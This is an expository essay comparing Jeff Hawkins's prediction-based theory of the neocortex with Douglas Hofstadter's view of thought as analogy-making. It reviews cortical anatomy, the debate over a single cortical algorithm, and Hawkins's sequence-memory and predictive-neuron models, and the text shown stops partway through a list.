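# Prediction and analogy: Jeff Hawkins's and Douglas Hofstadter's accounts of thought, and what they offer machine intelligence

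## The neocortex, and the two writers who set out to explain thought

Jeff Hawkins and Douglas Hofstadter are American writers who have each proposed a general account of how thinking works. Hawkins, an engineer known for his work on handheld computers, holds that the neocortex, the folded outer sheet of the mammalian brain, runs the same algorithm everywhere. He thinks this algorithm learns a model of the world and predicts what comes next. Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist, holds that thinking is analogy-making, which means recognizing something new as a case of something already known. Both accounts have readers among people who try to build intelligent machines.

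Hawkins's account is a theory about the neocortex and is hard to follow without some anatomy. Hofstadter's requires almost none, because he works mostly from what people say, remember and notice.

### The sheet, its layers and its columns

The neocortex makes up about nine tenths of the human cerebral cortex, and people use it in perception, movement, language and planning. It is only a few millimetres thick. Like the rest of the brain, it contains neurons, cells that receive signals through branches (dendrites) and send them along a fibre (the axon) to junctions with other neurons (synapses). A slice under the microscope shows bands, because the types of neuron and their density change with depth. Anatomists call these bands layers, count up to six of them, and number them from the surface inward. Layer 6 rests on the white matter, the mass of axons that links distant parts of the brain.

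Neurons that lie above and below one another tend to respond to the same small part of the input, such as one patch of skin. A group of such neurons spanning all the layers of a narrow patch of neocortex is called a cortical column. *The Thousand Brains Theory 2.0* (Hawkins, Leadholm and Clay, 2025) puts a column's diameter at around 0.3 to 0.6 millimetres. Neighbouring columns respond to different or partly overlapping parts of the input. The physiologist Vernon Mountcastle described columns in the 1950s and later proposed that they are copies of one general computing unit. Hawkins adopted this proposal, but other neuroscientists dispute it.

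Anatomists also divide the sheet into regions. Each region contains many columns and has its own connections with the rest of the brain. V1, the primary visual region, lies at the back of the head, and V2, the second visual region, borders it. S1 is the primary region for touch, and A1 is the primary region for hearing.

### From the eye to the second visual region

The path is easiest to follow in vision. Light falls on the retina, the light-sensitive tissue at the back of the eye. Axons from the retina run to the thalamus, a structure deep in the middle of the brain, and end on relay cells in a cluster called the lateral geniculate nucleus. The relay cells send their own axons to V1, chiefly to layer 4 but also to the border of layers 5 and 6. Layer 4 cells pass the signal to layer 3 cells just above them in the same column. Layer 3 cells send axons down through the white matter and up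 into layer 4 of V2. The same steps then repeat through a chain of regions.

Signals that run this way, from regions nearer the senses to regions further away, are called feedforward signals. Feedback signals run the other way and take a different route through the layers. A cell in layer 6 of V2 sends an axon to V1, where it climbs to layer 1 and spreads over several columns. Neurons with cell bodies in layers 2, 3 and 5 extend dendrites up towards layer 1, where the axon can form synapses with them. *The Role of Cortico-Thalamo-Cortical Circuits in Language* describes the same arrangement, with layers 2 and 3 for feedforward output, layer 4 for feedforward input and layer 1 for feedback input, but adds layer 5 as a second source of feedback.

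Many theories of the cortex assume that the feedforward and feedback routes form loops between pairs of regions, but for a long time nobody knew whether the cells that send signals forward receive any feedback directly. In *A direct interareal feedback-to-feedforward circuit in primate visual cortex*, Siu, Balsor and colleagues (2021) looked for such contacts in macaque monkeys. They used viruses to trace connections across a single synapse, which let them identify the cells that directly contact V1 neurons whose axons go to V2. These included cells in V2 but not cells in the other regions that send axons to V1. A V1 neuron that sends signals to V2 can therefore receive feedback directly from V2 cells.

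This wiring doesn't establish what the returning signals are for. *Layer 6 corticocortical neurons are a major route* lists several functions that neuroscientists have proposed: adjusting how a region processes its input, making the signal more faithful, bringing in context, and forming predictions. Hawkins has built his career on prediction, which is only one of these proposals.

The thalamus acts as a gate to the neocortex. According to Hawkins and colleagues, all the input that drives the neocortex from elsewhere in the brain passes through relay cells in the thalamus. Many more axons run from the neocortex back to the thalamus than bring driving input to the relay cells. Physiologists believe that most of these returning axons change how relay cells respond to their driving input rather than making them fire, which gives the neocortex some influence over what gets through.

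The cortex is only partly a hierarchy, an arrangement in which each region works on the output of the region below it, as V2 does with the output of V1. V2 also receives visual input through the thalamus that bypasses V1. Axons run in both directions between the primary regions for sight, touch and hearing, although none of these ranks above the others. And as far as anatomists know, every column has a motor output, even in regions that textbooks classify as sensory. In visual regions, certain layer 5 cells send axons to the superior colliculus, a structure that generates eye movements. Branches of the same axons carry a copy of the motor command through the thalamus to the next region up.

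Hawkins and colleagues call this arrangement a heterarchy, meaning that regions work both in sequence and in parallel, each with its own input and output. They have an interest in describing it this way, because their theory treats every column as a complete system for sensing and moving. *A Laminar Organization for Selective Cortico-Cortical Communication* also questions the simpler account, pointing out that layer 1 receives axons from the thalamus and from feedforward cells as well as feedback. Assigning one job to each layer is therefore a simplification, but a useful one, and most theories of cortical prediction start from it.

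### Jeff Hawkins

Hawkins was born in 1957 and took a degree in electrical engineering at Cornell University in 1979. He went into the computer industry, became interested in pattern recognition, and in 1986 enrolled in the biophysics programme at the University of California, Berkeley. Berkeley rejected his proposal to write his doctorate on a theory of the neocortex, but while there he patented a program that classified handwritten text. He returned to industry, worked on one of the first tablet computers, and founded Palm in 1992. In 1998 he founded Handspring with two colleagues from Palm. These companies made the PalmPilot organiser and the Treo, an early smartphone.

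In 2002 Hawkins returned to the subject Berkeley had refused him and founded the Redwood Neuroscience Institute, which he directed until 2005, according to MIT Technology Review's *Jeff Hawkins*. The institute is now at Berkeley. In 2005 he founded the company Numenta with Donna Dubinsky, formerly chief executive of Palm, and the researcher Dileep George. Numenta released its code for a new kind of AI under an open licence in November 2024. In January 2025 it announced that this work, the Thousand Brains Project, had become an independent nonprofit. Viviane Clay directs the project, and Hawkins became a research adviser and board member.

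Hawkins's theory has had two main versions. *On Intelligence*, which he wrote in 2004 with the science journalist Sandra Blakeslee, sets out the memory-prediction framework, in which the neocortex stores sequences of patterns and recalls them to predict what comes next. Regions higher in the hierarchy predict over longer stretches of time. The book describes prediction as "the crux of intelligence" (quoted in Publishers Weekly). The Thousand Brains theory, which he presented to general readers in *A Thousand Brains* (2021), keeps the idea of one algorithm but gives each column a much larger role. Each column learns models of whole objects by combining what its patch of the sensor detects with information about the sensor's movement, and columns that sense the same object then reach a consensus about what it is.

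### Douglas Hofstadter

Hofstadter is a professor of cognitive science and computer science at Indiana University, and also holds posts in philosophy, comparative literature and psychology. He is best known for *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, which was published in 1979 and won a Pulitzer Prize the following year. One of its main subjects is the strange loop, his term for a system whose high-level patterns refer back to the system itself. The computer scientist Aaronson recalls in *LLMs and self-referentiality* (2026) that many readers came away thinking self-reference would turn out to be the secret of intelligence.

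Hofstadter's claim about analogy belongs to a different, long-running strand of his work. In the early 1980s he started the Fluid Analogies Research Group, whose members write computer programs that model human thought in microworlds, small artificial domains that isolate one mental process. The Center for Research on Concepts and Cognition's *FARG Research Overview* lists nearly a dozen of these programs. Jumbo made plausible anagrams from a set of letters. Seek-Whence looked for the pattern behind a sequence of whole numbers. Copycat, which he developed with Melanie Mitchell between 1983 and 1990, worked on puzzles such as "If abc changes to abd, what does xyz change to?" Later programs took on typefaces, triangle geometry and melody.

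Hofstadter's longest statement of the thesis is *Surfaces and Essences*, a book he wrote in French and English with the French researcher Emmanuel Sander. The Brooklyn Rail's *Douglas Hofstadter and Emmanuel Sander* (2013) quotes their remark that the book has two originals, each a translation of the other, or perhaps neither. They hold that "without analogies there can be no concepts", and without concepts no thought. In their view, every concept a person has grew out of a long succession of analogies, most of them unconscious, and new analogies keep calling up those concepts as the person tries to make sense of what is in front of them.

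"Analogy" here covers far more than deliberate comparisons. The Center for Research on Concepts and Cognition describes a continuum that runs from recognising the colour red, through recognising a red apple on a brown table and a mess in the back seat of a car, to recognising a mess in a friend's love life. In each case, a person links a rough picture of the present situation to something already in memory. The group therefore thinks people make analogies many times a second, and it rejects the usual phrase "analogical reasoning" because it suggests a special technique for solving problems.

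### What each man is trying to explain

Hofstadter asks what happens when a thought comes to mind. In *Presidential Lectures*, he gives the example of reading a newspaper article about one group of people violently driving out another. The phrase "ethnic cleansing" pops into his head, although it appears nowhere in the article. He could have had the same thought if he had heard the article read aloud or read it in Braille, so it seems wrong to say that he saw ethnic cleansing, heard it, or felt it with his fingertips. He wants to know how the story as a whole brought up that phrase rather than another.

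Hawkins asks what the neocortex computes. His paper with Leadholm and Clay sets out to explain facts like those above: why feedback axons end where they do, why a visual column has a motor output, and what the thalamus does to signals passing through it. A good answer identifies which cells do what, and recordings from the right layer could count against it. Hofstadter's programs contain nothing that corresponds to layer 4. He looks for support in ordinary speech, sudden remindings, and slips such as "easy-go-lucky", which combines two stored phrases.

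Hawkins and Hofstadter also want different things from a computer. Hawkins wants to build intelligent machines, and he thinks the way to do it is to find out how the neocortex works first. *Book Review* counted nine statements of that claim in the prologue and first chapter of his 2004 book. When the Thousand Brains Project became an independent nonprofit, Hawkins said Numenta would use this neuroscience to improve deep learning, the method behind today's language models. The nonprofit would use the same neuroscience to build an entirely new form of AI that learns by sensing and moving.

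Hofstadter's group, the Center for Research on Concepts and Cognition, writes, tests and revises programs, but says it is not doing artificial-intelligence research. It says it builds its models to understand human minds and to see how far ordinary computers are from them. It even says its researchers are delighted when a program makes a clumsy, stupid error. This makes the two bodies of work hard to score against each other, because a robot that mistakes a cup for a bowl is a setback for Hawkins, while a program that gets a letter puzzle wrong in the way a person might is a fairly good result for Hofstadter.

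Neither man seems to have written much, if anything, about the other, and the comparison comes mostly from people who have read both. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who was building a system of his own, made an early comparison in *On Biological and Digital Intelligence* (2004), his review of Hawkins's first book. He listed Hawkins and Hofstadter among thinkers who hold that a mind is a set of patterns in a physical system, and that it recognises patterns and produces more of them. The list, which he called fairly arbitrary, also included Marvin Minsky, Ray Kurzweil and the nineteenth-century philosopher Charles Peirce. Goertzel admitted that this philosophy was too broad to explain much about how a mind works.

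Hawkins's own wording suggests a closer link. In the 2004 book he defined intelligence as the brain's capacity to predict the future "by analogy to the past", a phrase singled out in a 2006 review in the IEEE Intelligent Informatics Bulletin. Goertzel noticed a similar idea in the book's explanation of creativity as metaphorical thinking, a kind of generalisation from memory. He thought this true but not very penetrating. Memory allows a great many generalisations, most of them bad, and he found no explanation in the book of how a mind picks the good ones.

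## Does one algorithm run throughout the neocortex?

Hawkins's programme rests on Vernon Mountcastle's 1978 proposal that every region of the neocortex does the same thing. If Mountcastle was right, anyone who works out what one patch does has explained them all, and an engineer can build one patch and copy it. If the regions do different things, the engineer has to build more kinds of parts, and a theory drawn from vision may explain little about planning or language.

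### Mountcastle's argument

Under the microscope, the cortical regions for hearing, touch and language look much alike. Mountcastle inferred that they probably all perform the same basic operation. In his view, the nerve fibres entering and leaving a region determine whether it handles sight or movement, and the same tissue with other connections would do another job. Information Philosopher's *Vernon Mountcastle* quotes him as writing that there is "nothing intrinsically motor about the motor cortex" and making the same point about the sensory regions. He added that this was unrelated to Karl Lashley's older notion of equipotentiality, on which one part of the cortex can take over from a damaged part. Mountcastle's proposal allows for people losing particular abilities after strokes, since the damaged region may have had connections that no other region has.

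The physiologists Hubel and Wiesel had a similar impression of the tissue. In *Brain Mechanisms of Vision* (1979), they estimated that each square millimetre of surface has about 100,000 neurons beneath it, and they found each layer markedly uniform from place to place.

Hawkins has called Mountcastle's paper "the Rosetta stone of neuroscience". He knew that anatomists had found many differences between regions, including their thickness, mix of cell types and length of sideways connections. He compared these anatomists to the naturalists who spent their careers cataloguing small differences between species, before Darwin asked why species were so alike. Hawkins wrote that Mountcastle had found a common algorithm, but as Information Philosopher points out, Mountcastle claimed only that the processing in each region is similar in kind.

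People who say the cortex is uniform can mean claims of quite different strength. The weakest is that the anatomy is similar, with the same layers and broad cell types connected in roughly the same way. A stronger claim is that every region learns by the same rule. Two regions could both follow the rule of strengthening a synapse whenever the cells on both sides of it fire together, yet end up calculating quite different things because their input differs. The strongest claim, and the one Hawkins needs, is that every region runs the same complete algorithm, with the same steps for storing, recalling and predicting patterns. *Computational diversity and the mesoscale organization of the neocortex*, a talk published by the Center for Brains, Minds and Machines, likewise separates people who think the cortex repeats one circuit from people who think it applies a few computational principles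 to varied input.

### Rewired ferrets and the visual cortex of blind people

The best-known evidence comes from Mriganka Sur and his collaborators, who operated on newborn ferrets so that signals from the eyes went to the auditory cortex. Ferrier (2014), in *Toward a Universal Cortical Algorithm*, reports that the grown animals responded to things they saw. Their auditory cortex had developed a map of the retina, with neighbouring cells responding to neighbouring points, and many of its cells responded like ordinary visual cells. Hawkins takes this to mean that the ferrets saw with tissue that normally processes sound. He also cites experiments in which surgeons moved pieces of visual cortex in newborn rats to the region for touch, where the tissue went on to process touch.

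Marcus, Marblestone and Dean (2014), in a set of frequently asked questions about their *Science* paper of that year, accept the ferret result but think people read too much into it. The rerouted auditory cortex kept some of its own properties, its anatomy changed only in part, and the animals' new visual system had defects. The surgeons also relied on growing axons to find their way, partly by following molecular cues that visual and auditory areas share but that might not work in other parts of the cortex. Most importantly, sight and hearing are both senses, so their primary regions might well share a method of recognising patterns while the prefrontal cortex, the area behind the forehead used for plans and rules, does something else. Marcus and his co-authors knew of no published success, in the decade after the ferret result, at sending visual input to a region that different.

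Ferrier describes a 2011 study in which Bedny and colleagues scanned people blind from birth and found that parts of their visual cortex responded to language. These areas seemed to take part in the same kind of language processing that particular areas of the left frontal and temporal lobes do in sighted people. Neuroscientists have often considered vision and language the two abilities most likely to have purpose-built circuits, so this result is harder for the critics to explain than the ferret results. It still doesn't establish that the cortex runs one algorithm, because a scan can show that a patch of cortex is active during a task and that its activity rises and falls with activity elsewhere, but not which steps the patch carries out.

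Hawkins also emphasizes sensory substitution, in which a device delivers one sense's information through another. The engineer Paul Bach-y-Rita built a system that turned images from a small camera on the forehead into patterns of points, which the wearer felt through a chip on the tongue. The climber Erik Weihenmayer, blind since the age of thirteen, tried it in 2003. He could make out a ball rolling towards him, reach for a drink and play rock, paper, scissors, and he eventually experienced the images as out in the room. This is good evidence that a brain can learn to use a pattern whichever sense delivers it. It's weaker evidence that cortical regions share one algorithm, since Weihenmayer could have done these things with touch regions, visual regions or both, whether or not they run the same algorithm.

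Experiments on learning support a common rule more directly. In the studies Ferrier reviews, infants and adults saw or heard a structured stream of pictures, speech sounds or tones. They split the stream into chunks where the next item was hardest to predict, then treated those chunks as parts of larger patterns. The results looked very similar across the three kinds of material. A shared learning rule would produce this similarity, but so would several separate circuits that had each evolved to find chunks.

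People who work on Hawkins's theory add an argument from evolution. In *Confusing cortical columns*, a thread on Numenta's forum, one contributor argues that the human neocortex grew too fast, over tens of thousands of years, for evolution to have invented much that was new, so it must have made more of what was already there. But fossil skulls show that most of the growth took place over about two million years, which gave evolution much more time to invent something new. The contributor's stronger argument is that people learn things, such as reading, that no ancestor needed for survival.

 

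Hawkins gives the example of an area of visual cortex that specialises in written letters and digits. Writing is too recent for genes to have specified that area, so experience must have made it.

### Where the regions differ

Marcus and his co-authors collect measurements that count against a single algorithm. Motor cortex has little or no layer 4, which receives feedforward input in other regions. The number of neurons under a given area of surface changes from the front of the brain to the back, at least in the upper layers. Even within the part of rodent S1 that serves the whiskers, some columns have 2.5 times as many neurons as others.

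The cells also differ. Interneurons are cells with short connections. Most of them quieten their neighbours, and anatomists sort them by the proteins they contain. About three quarters of those in V1 contain parvalbumin, whereas the largest group in prefrontal cortex, about 45%, contains calretinin. Pyramidal cells, the main excitatory type, have up to 23 times as many spines (the small bumps where most excitatory synapses sit) in prefrontal cortex as in the primary visual areas. Prefrontal neurons are also more likely to connect back to one another. Most excitatory synapses in the cortex weaken briefly when signals arrive in quick succession, but some in the frontal cortex get stronger.

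Local wiring also varies between regions. In motor cortex, the dominant connections run down from layer 2 to layer 5, while primary sensory regions have prominent connections running up from layer 4 to layers 2 and 3 and from layer 5 to layer 2. Regions that lie closer together are more alike in which genes are active, and one review listed 65 genes that are more active in particular regions. All these measurements date from 2014 or earlier.

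From this Marcus and colleagues argue that the cortex performs many elementary computations, which they compare to the basic instructions of a microprocessor. Sensory regions might have circuits for recognising patterns, and motor regions circuits for putting actions in order. Prefrontal cortex might have circuits for working memory and for variable binding, which means linking a placeholder such as "subject of the sentence" to whatever currently fills it, such as "dog" or "car". They suggest that development lays down the same basic arrangement of layers and cell shapes throughout the cortex, and that local molecular cues then determine the final wiring differently in each region, so two patches could look the same under a microscope but compute different things.

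They call their list of computations a preliminary guess. For variable binding alone, they describe four rival mechanisms and cannot say which the brain uses. Their list also includes some operations that they think are common to many areas, such as adjusting how strongly cells respond and routing signals, so their disagreement with Hawkins is partly about how much computation is not shared. But they object, with good reason, that forty years after neuroscientists first proposed a single repeated computation, its supporters had not agreed on what it was. Hawkins, Ahmad and Cui (2017) conceded something similar in *A Theory of How Columns in the Neocortex Enable Learning the Structure*, writing that connections follow similar patterns in all regions but that their exact role was a mystery.

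### The trouble with columns

Another criticism concerns the column, the unit that Hawkins thinks the cortex repeats. In 2005, fifty years after Mountcastle's discovery, Jonathan Horton and Daniel Adams reviewed the evidence and reported "the disappointing realization that the column may have no function". *The life of the cortical column* quotes them in its history of the idea.

Part of their case came from comparing animals. In many primates, V1 contains ocular dominance columns, patches of cells that favour one eye or the other, but some squirrel monkeys lack them. In *Monocular Cells Without Ocular Dominance Columns*, Adams and Horton (2006) recorded from single cells in nine squirrel monkeys and then labelled the columns. They reasoned that any difference between animals with and without columns should reveal what columns contribute to sight. An arrangement that healthy members of one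 species can lack is a poor candidate for the basic unit of intelligence.

Columns also have no visible edges. As an electrode moves sideways through the cortex, the responses it records shift abruptly about every half millimetre, but stained tissue shows no boundary at those points. Mountcastle knew this and proposed a smaller unit, the minicolumn, a thin vertical band of cells that he thought were more strongly connected up and down than sideways. According to *Developing Concepts for Neuroscience*, which asks whether neuroscientists should retire the word "column", better methods have shown that minicolumns are hard to delimit too. In one set of reconstructed cells from cat visual cortex, 90% of the synapses were with neurons more than 100 micrometres from the minicolumn.

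Numenta's researchers answered Horton and Adams in a summary that someone posted to the forum thread *The Cortical Column*. They wrote that their models used "column" only for minicolumns, and that larger groupings such as ocular dominance columns probably emerge through learning and aren't strictly necessary. This answer fits the company's earlier models better than it fits Hawkins's present theory, in which the larger column learns whole objects. But Hawkins uses the word for a convenient patch of tissue, big enough to include every type of cell, and doesn't claim that the larger column has a physical edge.

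That defence seems fair but limited. A continuous sheet could perform the same operation at every point without dividing into blocks, so the missing edges count against columns as separate units more than against a shared algorithm. Columns may also be useful. In *Columnar Architecture Improves Noise Robustness in a Model Cortical Network*, Bush and Mainen (2015) simulated a square millimetre of layers 2 and 3 of cat V1. With columns, the network settled on the right pattern faster and more accurately despite noise than it did with the scattered arrangement found in rodents. But the rodent neocortex works without these columns in V1, so they seem more likely to be an optional improvement than an essential part.

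### Settings of one circuit

Hawkins in effect treats the regional differences as different settings of one circuit. He and his colleagues grant that the details vary with the species and the sense involved, and they take most of their examples from the first two visual regions, but they believe the same general principles apply across the whole neocortex. The contributor to *Confusing cortical columns* says more bluntly that what columns have in common overwhelms their differences.

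The missing layer 4 shows how such a reply works. Ferrier points out that primary motor cortex is at the bottom of the hierarchy for action. No lower region sends it feedforward signals, so it has little need for a layer that receives them. This explanation is a bit too simple, because Ferrier also describes feedforward axons running from S1 to motor cortex, but it shows how a circuit could lose a layer and still be the same circuit.

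If any difference can count as a setting, no observation could refute the reply. Ordinarily, a setting is a quantity, such as the number of cells, how densely they connect or how long they keep firing. A circuit would be different if cells of the same type connected to different partners, or if synapses changed by a different rule. To refute Hawkins, researchers would need to find a region that depends on such a difference to do its job and develops it whatever input the region receives. The second condition matters because Hawkins already expects different input to change the tissue in different ways.

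One test would be to repeat the ferret operation with prefrontal cortex as the target. If the visual axons made healthy connections there but no visual map appeared, the tissue itself would be the likely reason. Another would be to compare the fine wiring of two regions. In mouse S1, a combination of molecular markers appears to govern where certain layer 5 cells send their long axons. When Marcus and his co-authors wrote, nobody knew whether such a code also governs which neighbours a cell connects to. If it does, and the code differs between regions before experience has shaped them, it would be hard to keep describing the differences as settings.

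*Circuital and Developmental Explanations for the Cortex*, a 2020 paper quoted in the thread on Numenta's forum, takes a middle position. It argues that the search for one finished circuit will fail because it ignores how much the cortex changes as it develops. On this account, the regions share a strategy by which a basic circuit gradually turns into many different ones, depending on its input. This fits the evidence from the ferrets and the blind volunteers at least as well as Hawkins's version does. It would also leave an engineer with more to do, since they would have to reproduce the right course of development as well as the starting circuit.

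### Ferrier's test against the frontal cortex

Most of the evidence for uniformity comes from the back half of the brain, where the sensory regions are. Ferrier, then at Brown University, asked what a universal algorithm would need to run the frontal cortex too. His candidate was the family of hierarchical temporal memory (HTM) algorithms that Numenta built from Hawkins's theory. Researchers had tried them almost entirely on classifying patterns.

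He found two frontal abilities with no clear counterpart further back in the cortex. One is active maintenance, which keeps a pattern of activity going after its cause has disappeared, despite distractions, as when a person holds a rule in mind. The other is gating, which controls when a new pattern is stored and when a stored one can influence behaviour.

Ferrier attributes gating to structures outside the neocortex. The basal ganglia, a group of nuclei deep in the brain, normally steadily inhibit the parts of the thalamus that relay activity back to the frontal cortex. When they pause this inhibition, the gate opens and the activity gets through. The basal ganglia learn when to pause it through changes in dopamine, a chemical that certain midbrain cells release. These cells release a burst when something unexpectedly predicts a reward, and their release dips when an expected reward fails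 to arrive. A burst makes the same gate more likely to open in similar circumstances, and a dip makes it less likely.

A computer model by Frank and Badre shows how much this can achieve. The learner has to find out which of three buttons goes with each of eighteen images, which combine three shapes, three orientations and two frame colours. One version of the task has no pattern, so the learner must memorise all eighteen answers. In the other, the frame colour determines whether shape or orientation gives the answer, and a learner who notices this has far less to memorise. The model had four gates. Without being told that the colour was special, it learned to hold the frame colour in one frontal area and use it to select which other feature to let through to the response.

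With the basal ganglia handling gating, Ferrier concludes that active maintenance is the only built-in ability that frontal cortex needs and the rest of the cortex doesn't. He suggests two sources for it. Frontal cells form groups that excite one another and so can keep a signal circulating, and some can switch into a state in which they fire more readily.

This result gives Hawkins limited support. Frank and Badre's model shows that a fairly simple cortex plus gates can do the task, but they built it in a different framework, so it doesn't show whether HTM could. At the time, the version of HTM that Ferrier favoured had no feedback from higher regions to lower ones. Ferrier also says that nobody yet knew how the cortex forms abstract roles and fills them, which is the variable-binding problem that Marcus and his co-authors stress. Both sides discuss the dense connections among prefrontal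 cells, but Marcus sees them as evidence of a different circuit and Ferrier sees them as a modest extension of the common one. By the test above, denser connections would be a setting, but a switch inside the cell that sensory regions lack would be harder to describe that way.

Ferrier's defence of a uniform cortex also leaves much to be explained by other parts of the brain. On his account, the frontal cortex depends on the hypothalamus, the amygdala and related structures for motivation and emotion, and on the basal ganglia and dopamine for learning which patterns are worth keeping and acting on. The hippocampus helps to store and retrieve memories of particular events, and the cerebellum helps to coordinate movement. An engineer who copied the cortical algorithm perfectly would have a system that could learn patterns from any input it received, but would still have to give it drives and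 a way of choosing what to learn.

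## How Hawkins's hierarchy and model neuron make predictions

Hawkins proposes that the common algorithm is the sequence memory he set out in *On Intelligence* (2004). The book mostly describes regions and layers of the cortex. In 2016, he and Subutai Ahmad, a colleague at Numenta, described how single neurons could implement sequence memory, and the company built software on the same principles.

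### The altered front door

Hawkins introduces prediction with a thought experiment in which someone changes a person's front door while they are out, perhaps by moving the knob an inch, replacing a hollow door with solid oak or making the hinges squeak. The person will notice almost any such change within seconds of coming home. Hawkins concludes that all the brain regions involved predict their next input at the same time. He rejects the method a programmer might use, checking a stored list of the door's properties one by one, because the list would never end and neurons are too slow to get through it. Touch regions predict where the fingers will meet the knob, while hearing regions predict the sound of the hinges, and people become aware of these predictions only when one fails. Prediction here means that neurons become active before the input that normally drives them arrives.

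The altered door shows that people remember a great deal about their doors, but they could notice the change by comparing each sensation with memory after it arrived. Hawkins's example of missing a step on the stairs is harder to explain that way. The person gets a jolt as soon as the foot passes the height where the tread should have been. The foot feels nothing at that moment, so the surprise has to come from an expectation already in place.

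### A familiar album at three levels

To make such predictions, the cortex has to store sequences in a form that ignores incidental detail and recall a whole sequence from part of it. Hawkins often explains this with music. Suppose a listener plays a familiar album and three regions of the cortex handle it (a real brain would use more). The lowest stores phrases as sequences of intervals, the distances in pitch between successive notes. The middle region stores melodies as sequences of phrases, and the highest stores the album as a sequence of melodies. Because the lowest region stores intervals rather than notes, it can match a phrase in any key. Hawkins calls a pattern like this, which stays the same while the sensory details change, an invariant representation.

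Each region first sorts its input into a limited number of categories, since no sound ever repeats exactly, and then compares their order with the sequences it has stored. After a few intervals, the lowest region matches the start of a phrase and recalls the rest. It sends the middle region one steady pattern, which Hawkins calls the name of the sequence. The name is a group of cells that stay active as long as the phrase continues as expected. The middle region receives one phrase name after another, matches them to a melody, and sends the melody's name to the highest region. Activity therefore changes more slowly at each higher level, from several times a second at the bottom to perhaps once every few minutes at the top.

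Predictions travel down the hierarchy and gain detail. The highest region sends down the name of the current melody, and the middle region sends down the name of the melody's next phrase. The lowest region has to turn that name into a specific note. Suppose the phrase calls for a fifth, an interval such as C to G. The signal from above excites layer 2 cells in every column that stands for a fifth, including C–G, D–A and E–B. If the last note was D, the signal from below partly excites the columns for intervals that involve D, such as D–E, D–B and D–A. The D–A column receives both signals, so a cell in its layer 6 fires, and the region predicts an A.

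If some other note arrives, the lowest region passes it up. The note may begin a new phrase of the same melody, in which case the middle region can identify the phrase and send its name down. If the melody has just ended, the note goes up to the highest region, which matches it to the start of the next song. Input that fits nowhere keeps moving up. Predictive coding, a more exact scheme that other researchers developed, sends only errors upward, whereas Hawkins's regions also send names up.

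Hawkins fits all this to the wiring of the layers. Layer 1 receives the name of the sequence from layer 6 of the region above, and a delayed record of recently active columns from layer 5 cells by way of the thalamus. Together these signals identify the song and the place in it. When cells in layers 2, 3 and 5 fire, they strengthen whichever of their layer 1 synapses were active at the time. Eventually the pattern in layer 1 can make them fire before input comes from below.

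Hawkins also needs two other kinds of cell, one that stays active throughout a known sequence and represents its name, and one that fires only when the input is unexpected. He places the first in layer 2 and the second in the lower part of layer 3. But he calls this arrangement his current favourite among several, and admits that nobody knows enough about the cortex to say exactly how it performs these functions.

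### The hippocampus at the top

Hawkins places the hippocampus, which people need to form new memories, above the highest neocortical regions. He had avoided thinking about it for years, because the senses feed directly into the neocortex and he couldn't see why the neocortex should need another structure's help to learn. In late 2002 his colleague Bruno Olshausen pointed out that the connections of the hippocampus suggest it is the top of the cortical hierarchy. On this view, each region deals with the input it can predict, and input that no region can predict reaches the hippocampus, which stores it at once. The neocortex gradually learns it too if the person meets it repeatedly or keeps thinking about it.

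With practice, memories of sequences form again in lower and lower regions. A child learning to read needs most of the visual hierarchy to recognise a single letter. After years of reading, regions near the bottom can recognise letters, which leaves the higher regions free to learn words and phrases. Hawkins explains expertise the same way. He thinks an experienced designer quickly sees the flaws in a product because the lower regions already handle the basics.

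### Eleven predictions

The book ends with eleven predictions for experimenters to test. Several concern where and when brain activity should appear. Every region, including the primary sensory ones, should contain cells that become more active before an expected event. The more exactly the event's location is expected, the closer these cells should be to the senses. More novel events should cause activity further up the hierarchy. When someone suddenly makes sense of a puzzling picture, new predictions should spread down the hierarchy. Other predictions concern types of cell, including the name cells and the cells that respond only to surprises.

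Some of Hawkins's predictions test his theory more severely than others. He grants that most researchers already believed in invariant representations, so finding more of them would add little support for his theory in particular. Name cells could be hard to detect because their constant activity might amount to a single spike fired in unison. His theory depends much more on the claim that a neuron can detect a few synapses firing together on a thin dendrite. He writes that it would be difficult to keep the theory intact if neurons did not respond to such precise, sparse patterns.

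### Choosing among predictions

Hawkins partly answers Goertzel's complaint that the book never explains how a mind picks good generalisations. In the example, the overlap between the signals from above and below selects the D–A column. Such overlap can also settle ambiguous input, as when a listener hears a garbled word as the one that fits the sentence. But this works only once the region above has sent down the right name.

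Hawkins discusses a picture of scattered blots that turns out to contain a dalmatian. In his account, the higher regions try many hypotheses while the viewer is still confused, and each one conflicts with the input until one fits at every level of the hierarchy. He doesn't explain where the hypotheses come from or which ones the brain tries first. The order matters a great deal because the brain has a lifetime of stored patterns to choose from. He says only that the process by which a region learns its categories is complicated and not well understood.

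One way to choose is to use probability theory. In 2005 Dileep George and Hawkins published a model of the visual cortex as a Bayesian network, a set of connected units that combine evidence by the rules of probability. At each level the model learned which patterns usually follow one another as an object moves, and used these sequences to recognise the object despite changes in its appearance. In *Towards a Mathematical Theory of Cortical Micro-circuits* (2009), George and Hawkins developed the mathematics further under the name hierarchical temporal memory. Each unit in their hierarchy contains a detector for inputs that occur together and a set of Markov chains, which give the probability that one pattern will follow another. The units pass probabilities up and down the hierarchy until they reach a consistent interpretation.

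In his 2004 book, Hawkins imagines a region as a person sorting coloured paper who receives a sheet somewhere between red and orange. Its colour alone might favour red by 60 to 40, while the sequence so far favours orange by 90 to 10. Multiplying the probabilities gives 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06 for red and 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 for orange, so orange is six times as likely. George and Hawkins applied circuits derived from their equations to subjective contours, which are edges that people see where a picture has none. However, a unit can weigh only the patterns it has stored, so the model does not explain how a mind generalises well to something new.

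### A neuron that predicts its own activity

Numenta's later models start from the biology of single cells. When Hawkins wrote his book, most neuroscientists doubted that feedback could make particular neurons fire, because it arrives mainly at synapses far from the cell body, where a single synapse has almost no effect. Hawkins and Ahmad (2016) make these distant synapses the basis of prediction in *Why Neurons Have Thousands of Synapses*.

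Hawkins and Ahmad build on experiments showing that when 8 to 20 neighbouring synapses on a dendrite are active together, the dendrite generates its own electrical pulse, called an NMDA spike. Ahmad and Hawkins (2016), in *How do neurons operate on sparse distributed representations?*, add that the signals typically have to arrive within 1 to 5 milliseconds of one another. By the time the pulse reaches the cell body, it is usually too weak to make the cell fire, but it brings the cell's voltage closer to the firing point, sometimes for 50 to 200 milliseconds. Hawkins and Ahmad call this the predictive state, because they think it marks cells that are likely to receive feedforward input soon.

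Their model neuron has three groups of synapses:

- Synapses near the cell body receive feedforward input and can make the cell fire.
- Synapses on the basal dendrites, which branch out around the base of the cell, receive signals from nearby cells and detect what has just happened.
- Synapses on the apical dendrites, which reach up towards layer 1, receive feedback and can put the cell into the predictive state for a whole sequence at once.

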